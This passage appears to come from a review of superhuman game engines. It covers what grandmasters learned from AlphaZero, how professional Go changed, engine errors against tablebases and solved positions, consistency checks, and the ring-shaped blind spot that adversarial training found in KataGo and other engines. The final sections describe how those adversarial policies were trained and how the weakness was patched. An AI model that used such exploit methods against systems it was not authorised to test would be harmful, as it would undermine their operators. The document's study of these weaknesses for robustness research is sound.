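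The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. About 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. "Novel" here means only that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so some player may already have had the idea.

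One puzzle shows how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas. The grandmaster wanted to play the natural developing move 9.Be3. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5, which attacks the knight on f6 and provokes 9...h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved and the king is slightly weaker. Four moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of about three pawns by the conventional values. White is better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but losing if it is still on h7.

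Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held a world championship title, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the tests before and after this study and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
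|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper reports a 6-point gain for the fourth player, which would be consistent with 7 of 16. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make this overwhelming evidence of learning. But if each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker.

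A bigger weakness is that the experiment with grandmasters had no control group like the student networks trained on random positions. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero moves or took the second test without teaching. The players may have learned to expect strange, quiet moves instead of learning the concepts they were taught. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they already look for moves that aren't obvious. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

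The experiment counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The higher scores therefore show that the grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but their original choices may have been just as good in some puzzles. Playing matches from the puzzle positions, or analyzing them with a separately trained engine, would better test who was right.

The grandmasters' comments suggest they found the ideas both interesting and strange. They called one plan useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board than humans do. They also note that AlphaZero was trained to play optimally, whereas people try to exploit an opponent's limited time or energy. Some of the disagreements may therefore be differences in style.

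### How professional Go changed

After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, said computers had shown that humans were "completely wrong" about the game (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Professionals' games since then provide a larger test than four grandmasters can.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The quality score was

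100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move 49%, the professional's move scores 97%, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. The average quality of professionals' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs.

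To measure novelty, the researchers found the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first differed at move 10 scored 50. Novelty tends to fall over time because the database keeps growing, but it jumped after the engines arrived, as professionals left known sequences earlier.

The two changes were connected, though less strongly than the paper's title may suggest. Before the engines, the novel move in a game scored 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards it scored only 0.09 points lower. Novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, so novel moves nearly caught up but did not become better than the others. Only one of the 60 moves in each game counted as novel, so these moves directly account for about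 3% of the total improvement.

The professionals could simply have memorised engine moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, but quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just deviated from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have been no help.
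- Adding 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before the engines appeared, hardly changed the rise in novelty. The new human sequences were therefore not mostly copies of those engine games.

### An engine as the judge

KataGo learned in much the same way as the engines that professionals now study, so a player who picked up those engines' habits would get a higher score from KataGo even if the habits were no improvement. The tests for memorisation don't remove this problem, because KataGo also evaluated the moves in those tests. Such engines are far stronger than humans, but they have weaknesses that opponents can exploit, so not every evaluation is reliable.

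Results between professionals can't replace engine evaluations as a measure of whether play has improved. If all professionals improve equally, they still win half of their games against each other, and those of 2020 can't play those of 1990 at their peak.

Brinkmann and colleagues report that human moves matched those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often over the last 300 years of recorded Go games. The agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such engines became public, but the earlier increase can't be due to imitation and presumably happened because players were getting better at Go. This makes it more plausible that the engine's scores at least partly measure the quality of play, though it doesn't establish how much players have improved recently.

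Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals between 2014 and 2020. On average, a player's move had a win rate 3.5 percentage points lower than the engine's choice. Watching AlphaGo's games after March 2016 brought no meaningful improvement. The gap narrowed only after October 2017, when open programs such as Leela Zero let players see win rates and explore how the engine would answer other moves. Players could then test an unfamiliar move against the replies they feared, so their adopting it is better evidence that the move is good than if they had copied it from a famous game.

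*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment with a similar result. Korean Go players serving in the army without access to an open engine did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The comparison isn't perfect, because military service may also leave less time for Go. Together with the timing, it is still strong evidence that engines caused the change in play, although improvement was itself measured with an engine.

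### What remains of human openings

Beheim classified 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves, which doesn't require an engine. He found only 256 combinations after allowing for the board's symmetries, and the eight most common covered 90% of the games. He then measured how much the distribution of openings changed from each year to the next.

The difference peaked in 2018 and soon fell back to the level before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. The main families of openings that professionals established in the twentieth century survived, and the change was much smaller than in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals experimented with radically new openings. Beheim concludes that engines and people had largely converged. Ke Jie's verdict was much too harsh, at least for the first few moves.

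The stability is good evidence because professionals had good reason to abandon an opening that the engines rated as bad. The evidence is indirect, though, since Beheim excluded the engines' own games, and some of the stability could come from habit. His main measure also can't detect changes later in the opening, because it counts two games that begin on 4-4 points as the same even if one continues with an early 3-3 invasion. This explains how the families of openings could stay the same while Shin and colleagues found much more novelty in the moves that followed.

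Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", the extent to which fights in different parts of the board depend on each other. For each position, they added a stone at random empty points and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together in KataGo's ownership predictions. Tension is high when many of these groups and areas are strongly linked.

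Professional Go games have had more tension since 2016 than before. They now have almost as much as Leela Zero's games, which have slightly more in the middle of the game. But the increase began after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs using Monte Carlo tree search appeared around that time. Those programs still needed a large handicap against professionals, so they probably didn't teach the professionals much. The growth of online play is at least as plausible a cause.

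More tension doesn't mean better play. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, and for most of the game random moves produce more of it than professional moves do. The increase in tension is mainly a change in style, towards leaving several fights unresolved at once. Professionals have not copied the engines in every respect. They now play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, whereas a mixed group of tournament engines plays farther away and makes less contact. In balanced positions, human errors become steadily more frequent towards the end of the middle game, while those engines' error rates stay low.

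## Engines compared with perfect play

Exact game-theoretic values are a better standard than KataGo's evaluations, which may favour players who have learned to play like the engines. According to slides from the University of Alberta (2024), perfect play is unknown in the openings and middlegames of chess, Go and shogi. But exact values are available for chess positions with few pieces, some Go endgames and some small games, and researchers have used them to count the engines' mistakes.

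### Scoring moves and estimates

A move is a mistake if it lowers the value of the position for the player who makes it. With V(s) as the value for the player to move, the cost of move a is

cost(s,a) = V(s) + V(s after a)

If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a move's error is the position's value to the player before the move plus its value to the opponent afterwards. The values are added because the second is from the opponent's point of view. A move that keeps a win has an error of 1 + (−1) = 0, one that turns a win into a draw has an error of 1, and one that turns a win into a loss has an error of 2. A slow win still counts as perfect play. Every move in a lost position has an error of 0, so such tests usually leave out positions where all moves lead to the same result.

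An engine's estimate v can also be compared with V(s), and an engine may choose moves well but estimate their values badly. To choose a perfect move, it only has to rank a perfect move first. Suppose A wins while B and C draw, and the engine estimates their values at 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. It plays A, which is perfect, although its estimate for A is 0.7 too low. If its estimate for B were only 0.15 higher, it would play B and turn the win into a draw.

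### Leela Chess Zero and tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three and four pieces, including the kings. The test covered nine endgames and used every position in which the choice of move affects the result. They compared a strong network from 2021 with one from early in the same training run, after 60 updates from random play. Haque's master's thesis (2021), which has the same title, adds the results for longer searches. The table shows the number of mistakes in the four-piece endgames.

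| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Early network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 400 simulations | Strong network, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
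| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 47,581 | 714 | 89 |

Without search, the early network made mistakes in 10% of the positions and the strong network in 0.23%. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made one mistake in about 230,000 positions. The early network made 79,991 mistakes with the same search, more than the strong network made without search. The strong network was also somewhat larger, so the difference may not be due to training alone. In the three-piece endgames, 400 simulations were enough for the strong network to play perfectly.

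This is the clearest evidence that a self-play engine can come very close to perfect play. But some of the strong network's accuracy here may come from training results that Leela's developers corrected with tablebases.

Accuracy also fell sharply with a fifth piece. Haque tested a 1% sample of the five-piece endgame with queen and rook against queen, which can take 131 half-moves to win. The strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of the positions without search and in 0.028% with 1,600 simulations, about 65 times its rate in the four-piece endgames. Haque chose this endgame partly because it is hard, so the increase can't be extrapolated to a full board of 32 pieces.

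Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of half-moves to checkmate or, for drawn positions, by the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. Without search, the network did worst at lengths that were rare in the tablebase, even when the win was short. With 400 simulations, it made mistakes only in positions with long wins or losses. They did not count how often positions of these rarer lengths occurred in training, so the link between rarity and error is only suggestive.

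### When a longer search does worse

In a few positions, the strong network picked the correct move without search but switched to a wrong one with search. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2 against Black's king on b1 and pawn on g7. White wins with 1.d4. Both pawns promote, and after 5.d8=Q g1=Q 6.Qd3+ Kc1 7.Qc3+ Kd1 8.Qa1+ Black's king must move, and White takes the queen behind it.

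The policy slightly preferred 1.d4, but with up to 1,600 simulations the search chose 1.Kb3, which only draws. The value network rated the positions on the way to 8.Qa1+ as nearly even, and gave White more than 0.99 only when the queen was about to be captured. The search reached those positions after about 2,200 simulations and chose 1.d4 from 2,700 onward. Because Q is an average of value estimates, more simulations can add more wrong estimates until the search looks far enough ahead.

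The wrong choice can last much longer. In one position with queen and rook against queen, the search found a winning move with up to 36 simulations, preferred drawing moves from 37 to 80,187, and then switched to another winning move. At the usual settings for a test or a game, a user who doubled the search time would have seen the same wrong answer and might have taken it as confirmation.

### KataGo and solved Go endgames

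No tablebase covers full-sized Go, but some endgames can be solved exactly. Late in a game, safe stones may divide the board into small areas that no longer affect each other. A solver can analyse each area separately and use combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into independent parts, to find the best move overall.

Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo with such a solver in *Analysing KATAGO*. They started with 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's *Mathematical Go*. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used versions with clearer boundaries between areas, positions from perfectly played continuations, and simpler problems made from parts of problem C.11. The table shows how often KataGo chose a move that kept the best result, averaged over five runs.

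| Test set | Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of problem C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The scores in the last two rows are higher partly because many of those positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. KataGo, using 500 visits per move, kept the win against the solver in 90.8% of the games that began from positions in the perfect games. Even a small error rate per move adds up over a game, and one mistake against a perfect opponent is enough to lose.

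Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily on the original and modified problems, to about 60%. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In the modified version of C.11, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It also estimated high chances of winning for the losing moves, so it had little basis for telling them from winning ones. In problem C.3 it never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits, and it gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning in a position that White wins.

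KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, narrow areas whose values differ by tiny amounts. It often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. Some of these smaller moves still win. In positions where one kind of move gained the most locally, the strong network with 100 visits chose a winning move 97.6% of the time in the perfect games, but a move with the largest gain only 85% of the time. For the parts of C.11, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. Winning with a smaller move is not a mistake under the rules, but a student of the endgame might want to know the larger one.

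The original problems show that a superhuman engine can misplay positions that look simple. They don't measure how often KataGo misplays ordinary endgames, because they are few and were composed to punish the slightest inaccuracy.

### Tic-tac-toe and rarely visited positions

Tic-tac-toe has so few legal positions that researchers can check an engine's estimate for every one. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on half a million games and had it play 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent for each of five random seeds. It soon learned to play optimally, which leads to a draw. Yet its value network was badly wrong about some positions and occasionally predicted with confidence that a player who could win would lose.

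These errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training. The average squared error in unseen positions was 1.44, equivalent to an error of 1.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also trained a version whose games began from random legal positions, and it made almost no estimates with a squared error above 3. This supports the explanation, which Haque and colleagues could only suggest, that the network learns from the positions in its games and good players keep avoiding the same positions.

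Grupen and colleagues also report that the policy and the value estimates often contradict each other, but their measure exaggerates the problem. They convert the value v of each possible next position into a move probability proportional to e^v, then calculate the policy's divergence from these probabilities. If one of nine moves wins and the others lose, perfect values (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) give the winning move a probability of e/(e + 8/e) ≈ 0.48. A perfect policy gives it 1, so the divergence is −ln 0.48 ≈ 0.73 even though the policy and the values agree completely. Individual positions are better evidence, such as one in which the policy picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

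In larger games, the researchers searched for misjudged positions by making AlphaZero play the move it considered worst at every turn. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, this produced 52,768 endgame positions with a squared error above 1. In tic-tac-toe on a 4 by 4 board, it produced 10,241. Because the method looks for errors, these numbers don't measure how often errors occur in normal games. However, an opponent who can steer the game towards such positions may be able to exploit them.

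### Nim and other parity games

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game has had a complete solution since 1901. To apply it, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win by making every count even.

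Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001 in binary. The columns contain 1, 2, 1 and 5 ones, so three of the counts are odd. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves two (0010) and makes all the counts even.

Zhou and Riis (2022, *Impartial Games*) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and tested it on a position where taking eight counters loses. The program's policy gave that move a probability of 97.4%. The value network rated the move as bad, but after more than four million simulations the search had given the winning move only 0.00021% of its visits, or about nine. From the usual starting position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the same program gave the correct move a probability of 97.9%.

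Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly in every position that can arise. The distinction matters for openings because a champion can keep the game within positions it plays correctly.

The program did worse on larger boards. After 500 rounds of training, its value network identified the winner in 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. In the seven-heap starting position, the program did not find any of the three winning moves, even with four million simulations.

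Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. If one digit in a long string of zeros and ones is hidden, the other digits don't help determine whether the number of ones is odd. Likewise, seeing most of a Nim position may not help determine who is winning. In chess, by contrast, an extra rook usually helps even if part of the board is hidden, so a network can start with rough estimates and improve them.

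Two control experiments with five heaps support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for each position, the program chose correct moves about twice as often as the network's policy did. In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the original network learned it within ten rounds.

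The controls don't fully explain the collapse at seven heaps, because the amount of training per position also changed. There are 3,840 positions with five heaps and 645,120 with seven. If each round used 100 games of average length, training supplied about 130 examples per position with five heaps but barely more than one with seven. Much longer training might improve play with seven heaps, although a person who knows the rule needs no examples.

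Parity comes up in chess mainly in endgames where having to move is a disadvantage. Zhou and Riis built a pawn ending that works like a small game of Nim, and Leela's policy gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%. The value network rated the correct move higher, and the search switched to it within a few simulations. Parity is a smaller problem in chess because it decides few positions and the search can often calculate the result.

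### Small-board Go as a test of opening theory

None of these tests covers the opening of a game whose openings people have studied. The nearest substitute is Go on very small boards. KataGo's developers have published opening books for boards from 6 by 5 to 9 by 9, which record the engine's evaluations of a large tree of moves. To build them, KataGo repeatedly searched positions in the tree, excluding the moves already recorded for each position. It therefore examined moves that an ordinary search would have barely considered, which corrected many errors in its normal evaluations.

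The developers suspect, but have not proved, that most of the preferred lines in the 7 by 7 book are optimal. As the book grew fiftyfold, the evaluations of the main lines hardly changed in the first five to seven moves. The developers also had KataGo search more deeply into lines that people had recommended, and this never changed which line it rated best. This stability supports their view but is not conclusive, since all the evaluations come from KataGo's own networks and search.

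People had tried to solve the 7 by 7 board long before KataGo. Japanese amateurs and professionals analysed it before 1990, and the Chinese professional Li Zhe led another attempt in 2015. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) compares these analyses with the book. The main results depend on how the game is scored:

| Scoring | Earlier consensus | KataGo's book |
|---|---|---|
| Area scoring (as in China), which counts stones and territory | Black wins by 9 | Black wins by 9 |
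| Japanese scoring, which counts territory and captures | Black wins by 9 | Black wins by 8 |

The missing point comes from a cut that White can play at move 12. Black can capture the stone, but the exchange makes a later White move more threatening. The cut justifies an earlier solid connecting move that most human analysts had rejected. Under area scoring, the connection is only as good as the moves they preferred, so the mistake did not affect their result. Chou and colleagues' program Meta-MCTS had found the critical moves in 2011, but it played some of the lines badly, and its creators did not publish the consequences for Japanese scoring.

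The book also lists the two main human choices in that position as optimal under area scoring, along with two other moves. One is a strange-looking cut that Li Zhe had mentioned but left for readers to work out. The other makes what Go players call bad shape, an inefficient arrangement of stones. In a later position, KataGo rates twelve moves as equally good. People had found correct moves but not all of them, as one would expect if they relied on a sense of good shape to decide what to analyse.

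The developers also used human analyses to decide which lines to examine. In one position, KataGo chose a diagonal move that the early Japanese analysts had found and some later ones had forgotten. If the book is right, human theory on this tiny board was nearly correct, off by one point under one scoring system.

Confidence in KataGo's evaluations drops as the board grows. On 8 by 8, KataGo reversed its evaluation of important lines several times. Its developers describe the 9 by 9 opening book as the opinions of a strong engine rather than anything close to a solution. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* lists four first moves that seem optimal. Strong programs almost never play the 3-5 point, one of the four, probably because Black must then play more precisely to keep the game balanced.

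The status of opening on the 3-4 point is less settled. Earlier networks rated it playable, even after hundreds of millions of visits. In 2023 the developers spent about three months training a network for the 9 by 9 board, and it found a new reply that seems to win for White. In February 2026 they enlarged the 9 by 9 books by around 70%. The update fixed various blind spots and changed the evaluation of several lines a few moves into the game from drawn to won or lost, or the reverse. A full-sized board has more than four times as many points, so KataGo's opening evaluations there deserve even more doubt.

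### Contradictions as evidence of error

Even where nobody knows the right answer, two answers that can't both be right reveal a mistake. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in Leela's evaluations after searches of 400 nodes (positions). If Leela gives the values a and b to two positions with the same true value V, then

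|a − V| + |b − V| ≥ |a − b|

so at least one estimate is wrong by half the difference or more. They used four tests:

- Board transformations rotate or reflect a position without pawns or castling, which leaves its value unchanged.
- Position mirroring swaps White's and Black's roles.
- A forced move is the only legal one, so playing it can't change the value of the game.
- Playing Leela's recommended move should leave its evaluation roughly the same, if the move is as good as Leela thinks.

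The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Test | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

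Leela's evaluations were usually consistent, but about 180 of the transformed positions (0.09%) produced large contradictions. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Some of these tests give clearer evidence of error than others. Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change the value of the position, so any difference in evaluation is an error. But the researchers generated those positions at random, and games between strong players rarely reach anything like them. The positions used to test forced and recommended moves came mostly from real games, but an evaluation can legitimately shift a little as the game gets closer to its end. Leela probably did well on mirrored positions because networks of this kind receive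 the board from the viewpoint of the player to move.

Searching eight times as many nodes reduced failures only to between a third and about a seventh of their original number. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that cause the largest contradictions. At 1,600 nodes, it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Stockfish also produced contradictions in every test, so the problem isn't limited to engines that learn through self-play.

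Consistency checks can only set a lower limit on error. Leela's contradictions show that it is sometimes wrong, but it could also be wrong where its evaluations are consistent. An engine that rated every position as even, for example, would pass all four tests perfectly.

### The checkmate in Plaskett's puzzle

A composed chess problem can provide an exact answer in a position too complex for tablebases. Gijs van Breukelen composed one of the best-known examples in 1970. English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, and only former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves, starting with the knight check 1.Nf6+ and giving up a bishop on move 3.

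Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Leela a corrected version of the puzzle and let it search 60 million nodes. Of these, 92.5% were in lines beginning with another knight move, 1.Nxe3, and 7.4% were in lines beginning with the winning move. The policy had given these moves probabilities of 15.8% and 7.4%. Leela did not find the checkmate and evaluated the position as badly losing for White. The paper also reports that Leela's first choice was a third move, promoting a pawn to a rook. This is hard to reconcile with the node counts, because the search normally plays the most-visited move, but neither 1.Nxe3 nor the promotion wins.

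When Maharaj and colleagues played 1.Nf6+ for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million nodes. Its original search had devoted 7.4% of 60 million nodes to that move, or about 4.4 million, so Leela may have come fairly close. Stockfish needed around 500 million nodes from the same position, but it examines nodes much faster, and it solved the full puzzle unaided in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela needed far fewer nodes once it was searching the right move, but its policy had directed most of the original search to other moves.

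## Agreement and shared mistakes among separately trained engines

Few positions have a known checkmate or an exact value, so people often check one engine's evaluation against another's. This is little help if both engines tend to make the same mistakes, which depends on what they have in common.

### What two engines can share

Separately trained engines may still share a seed, code, architecture, algorithm, training data or game. If two engines differ in one of these, that factor is less likely to explain why they agree.

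| The engines differ in | Their agreement is then less likely to come from |
|---|---|
| Seed | Luck in the starting weights and in the random moves of training |
| Code | A programming error |
| Architecture | The limits of one kind of network |
| Algorithm | Gaps in what self-play explores |
| Training data | One engine learning from the other's games |
| Game | A peculiarity of one game (this helps to compare methods, but not individual moves) |

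The AlphaZero runs that McGrath and colleagues compared differ only in their random seeds and the games that resulted. KataGo and ELF OpenGo also differ in code and network design, but both learned through self-play with tree search, and KataGo's networks were convolutional until 2026, like ELF OpenGo's. Leela Zero is even closer to ELF OpenGo because some of its training data came from ELF OpenGo's networks. Successive networks from one KataGo run share nearly everything, including most of their training games. A person who has never studied with an engine has only the game itself in common with these engines.

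### Four runs and two defences

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can diverge widely in the Ruy Lopez. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and, after a million steps, recorded the policy's probabilities for Black's third move without search.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
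| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

The four runs split evenly between the two main defences, so only two of the six possible pairs of runs share a favourite. That is the lowest number possible with two defences, and a coin toss for each run would give three on average. But in chess theory there is no major difference between the defences, so all four runs may be right.

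The runs agree much more about which moves deserve consideration than about which move is best. Counting how often their top choices match does not measure this agreement. Black has 30 legal moves here, and every run gives more than 93% of the probability to the same two. A uniform policy would give those two less than 7%.

Training can turn a tiny preference into a large one, so the lopsided percentages don't show that a run found one defence much better than the other. Suppose c_puct is 1, the policy gives each defence 50%, and the search values one of them 0.01 higher on the scale from −1 to 1. With 800 simulations per move, as in these runs, that defence receives about 57% of the visits. If the network adopts this share as its policy and the difference in value persists, the next search gives the defence 64% and the one after that 70%. If the two values are exactly equal, the visits follow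 the policy, so nothing pulls an existing preference back towards 50%. Chance early in training could therefore decide which defence a run ends up playing.

### Comparing evaluations instead of moves

When two engines choose the same move, this is weak evidence that they have judged the position correctly if it has several good moves. It is also weak evidence if only one move is reasonable, because both engines may recapture a queen even though one evaluates the position as winning and the other as losing.

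Evaluations make a better comparison than move probabilities. If both defences draw with perfect play, the positions after them have the same value, and a run that always plays the Berlin should still rate 3...a6 as about equal to it. Engines that choose different moves don't contradict each other if each rates the other's choice nearly as highly as its own. But if one run rated 3...a6 as a draw and another rated it as a loss, at least one of them would be wrong. The probabilities in the table can't show whether the runs disagree in this way, because a policy that prefers one move may give another sound move only 2%.

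Even accurate engines won't give identical evaluations, since each network learns the average result of its own imperfect games. A gap of 0.05 may reflect different mistakes the two engines make later in their games, but a gap of 0.8 is hard to explain that way. Two engines can also agree closely on a wrong evaluation.

The AlphaZero runs also resembled each other internally. When McGrath and colleagues repeated their search for human concepts on a second run, the concepts became detectable at similar points in training and at similar depths in the network. Runs can evidently develop much the same concepts even if they settle on different openings. The concepts found in the first run were therefore probably not due to luck. The similarity could still partly reflect the architecture, which was the same in both runs, and the probes tested for the same list of human concepts each time.

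### Ring-shaped groups in Go

The best-documented mistake that separately trained engines share involves ring-shaped groups of stones in Go. When a player surrounds a small enemy group, the surrounding stones may link into a closed loop. If the opponent then surrounds the loop from outside, the whole loop may run out of liberties and be captured. Human players see this danger easily, but KataGo often rated such a group as safe until it was too late to save it.

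Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo. As it improved, it faced versions of KataGo that were stronger or searched longer. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

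An earlier adversary had learned to make KataGo pass before removing hopeless enemy stones from its territory. The Tromp-Taylor rules count such stones as alive, so KataGo lost on points. The attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked it with a rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary, which discovered the ring.

Against KataGo without the added rule, the new adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, more than enough for superhuman play. With 10 million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 99%, and it often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

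The adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked roughly as a novice. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet most amateurs beat the adversary. A perfect player could not be part of such a circle, because it would never lose from a theoretically won position. The adversary's wins therefore show that KataGo makes real errors, and this conclusion doesn't require knowing the value of the starting position.

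### How other engines and people fared

Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary on two engines it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both opponents used tens of thousands of simulations per move. With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly range from 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and from 1.5% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so these results don't show that one engine is more vulnerable than the other.

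These rates are much lower than 97%, but even the best human players almost never beat such engines, and a novice would have even less chance. The adversary was also at a disadvantage in this test because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. An adversary trained directly against Leela Zero might do far better. The results show that the other engines have the weakness, but do not measure how serious it is.

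Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, provided stronger evidence by studying the adversary's games and then using the same plan without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then playing on KGS, and another after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to defeat ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. *Vision transformer*, a page from the team's later work, adds Golaxy, another Chinese engine, to the list.

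People don't share this mistake. According to the team's analysis of one game, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. An amateur's doubt about whether a ring is safe should therefore carry more weight than a superhuman engine's confidence that it is, and the same evaluation from a second engine adds almost no evidence.

The engines share the type of mistake rather than the exact losing sequence. Even within KataGo's own training run, an adversary trained against one network did worse against other networks, including weaker ones. The final ring attack worked well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training but not against a much earlier one. The early network did not seem to judge rings any better. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened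 to save the group.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. David Wu chose the positions by hand and included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against a new network that searched before moving.

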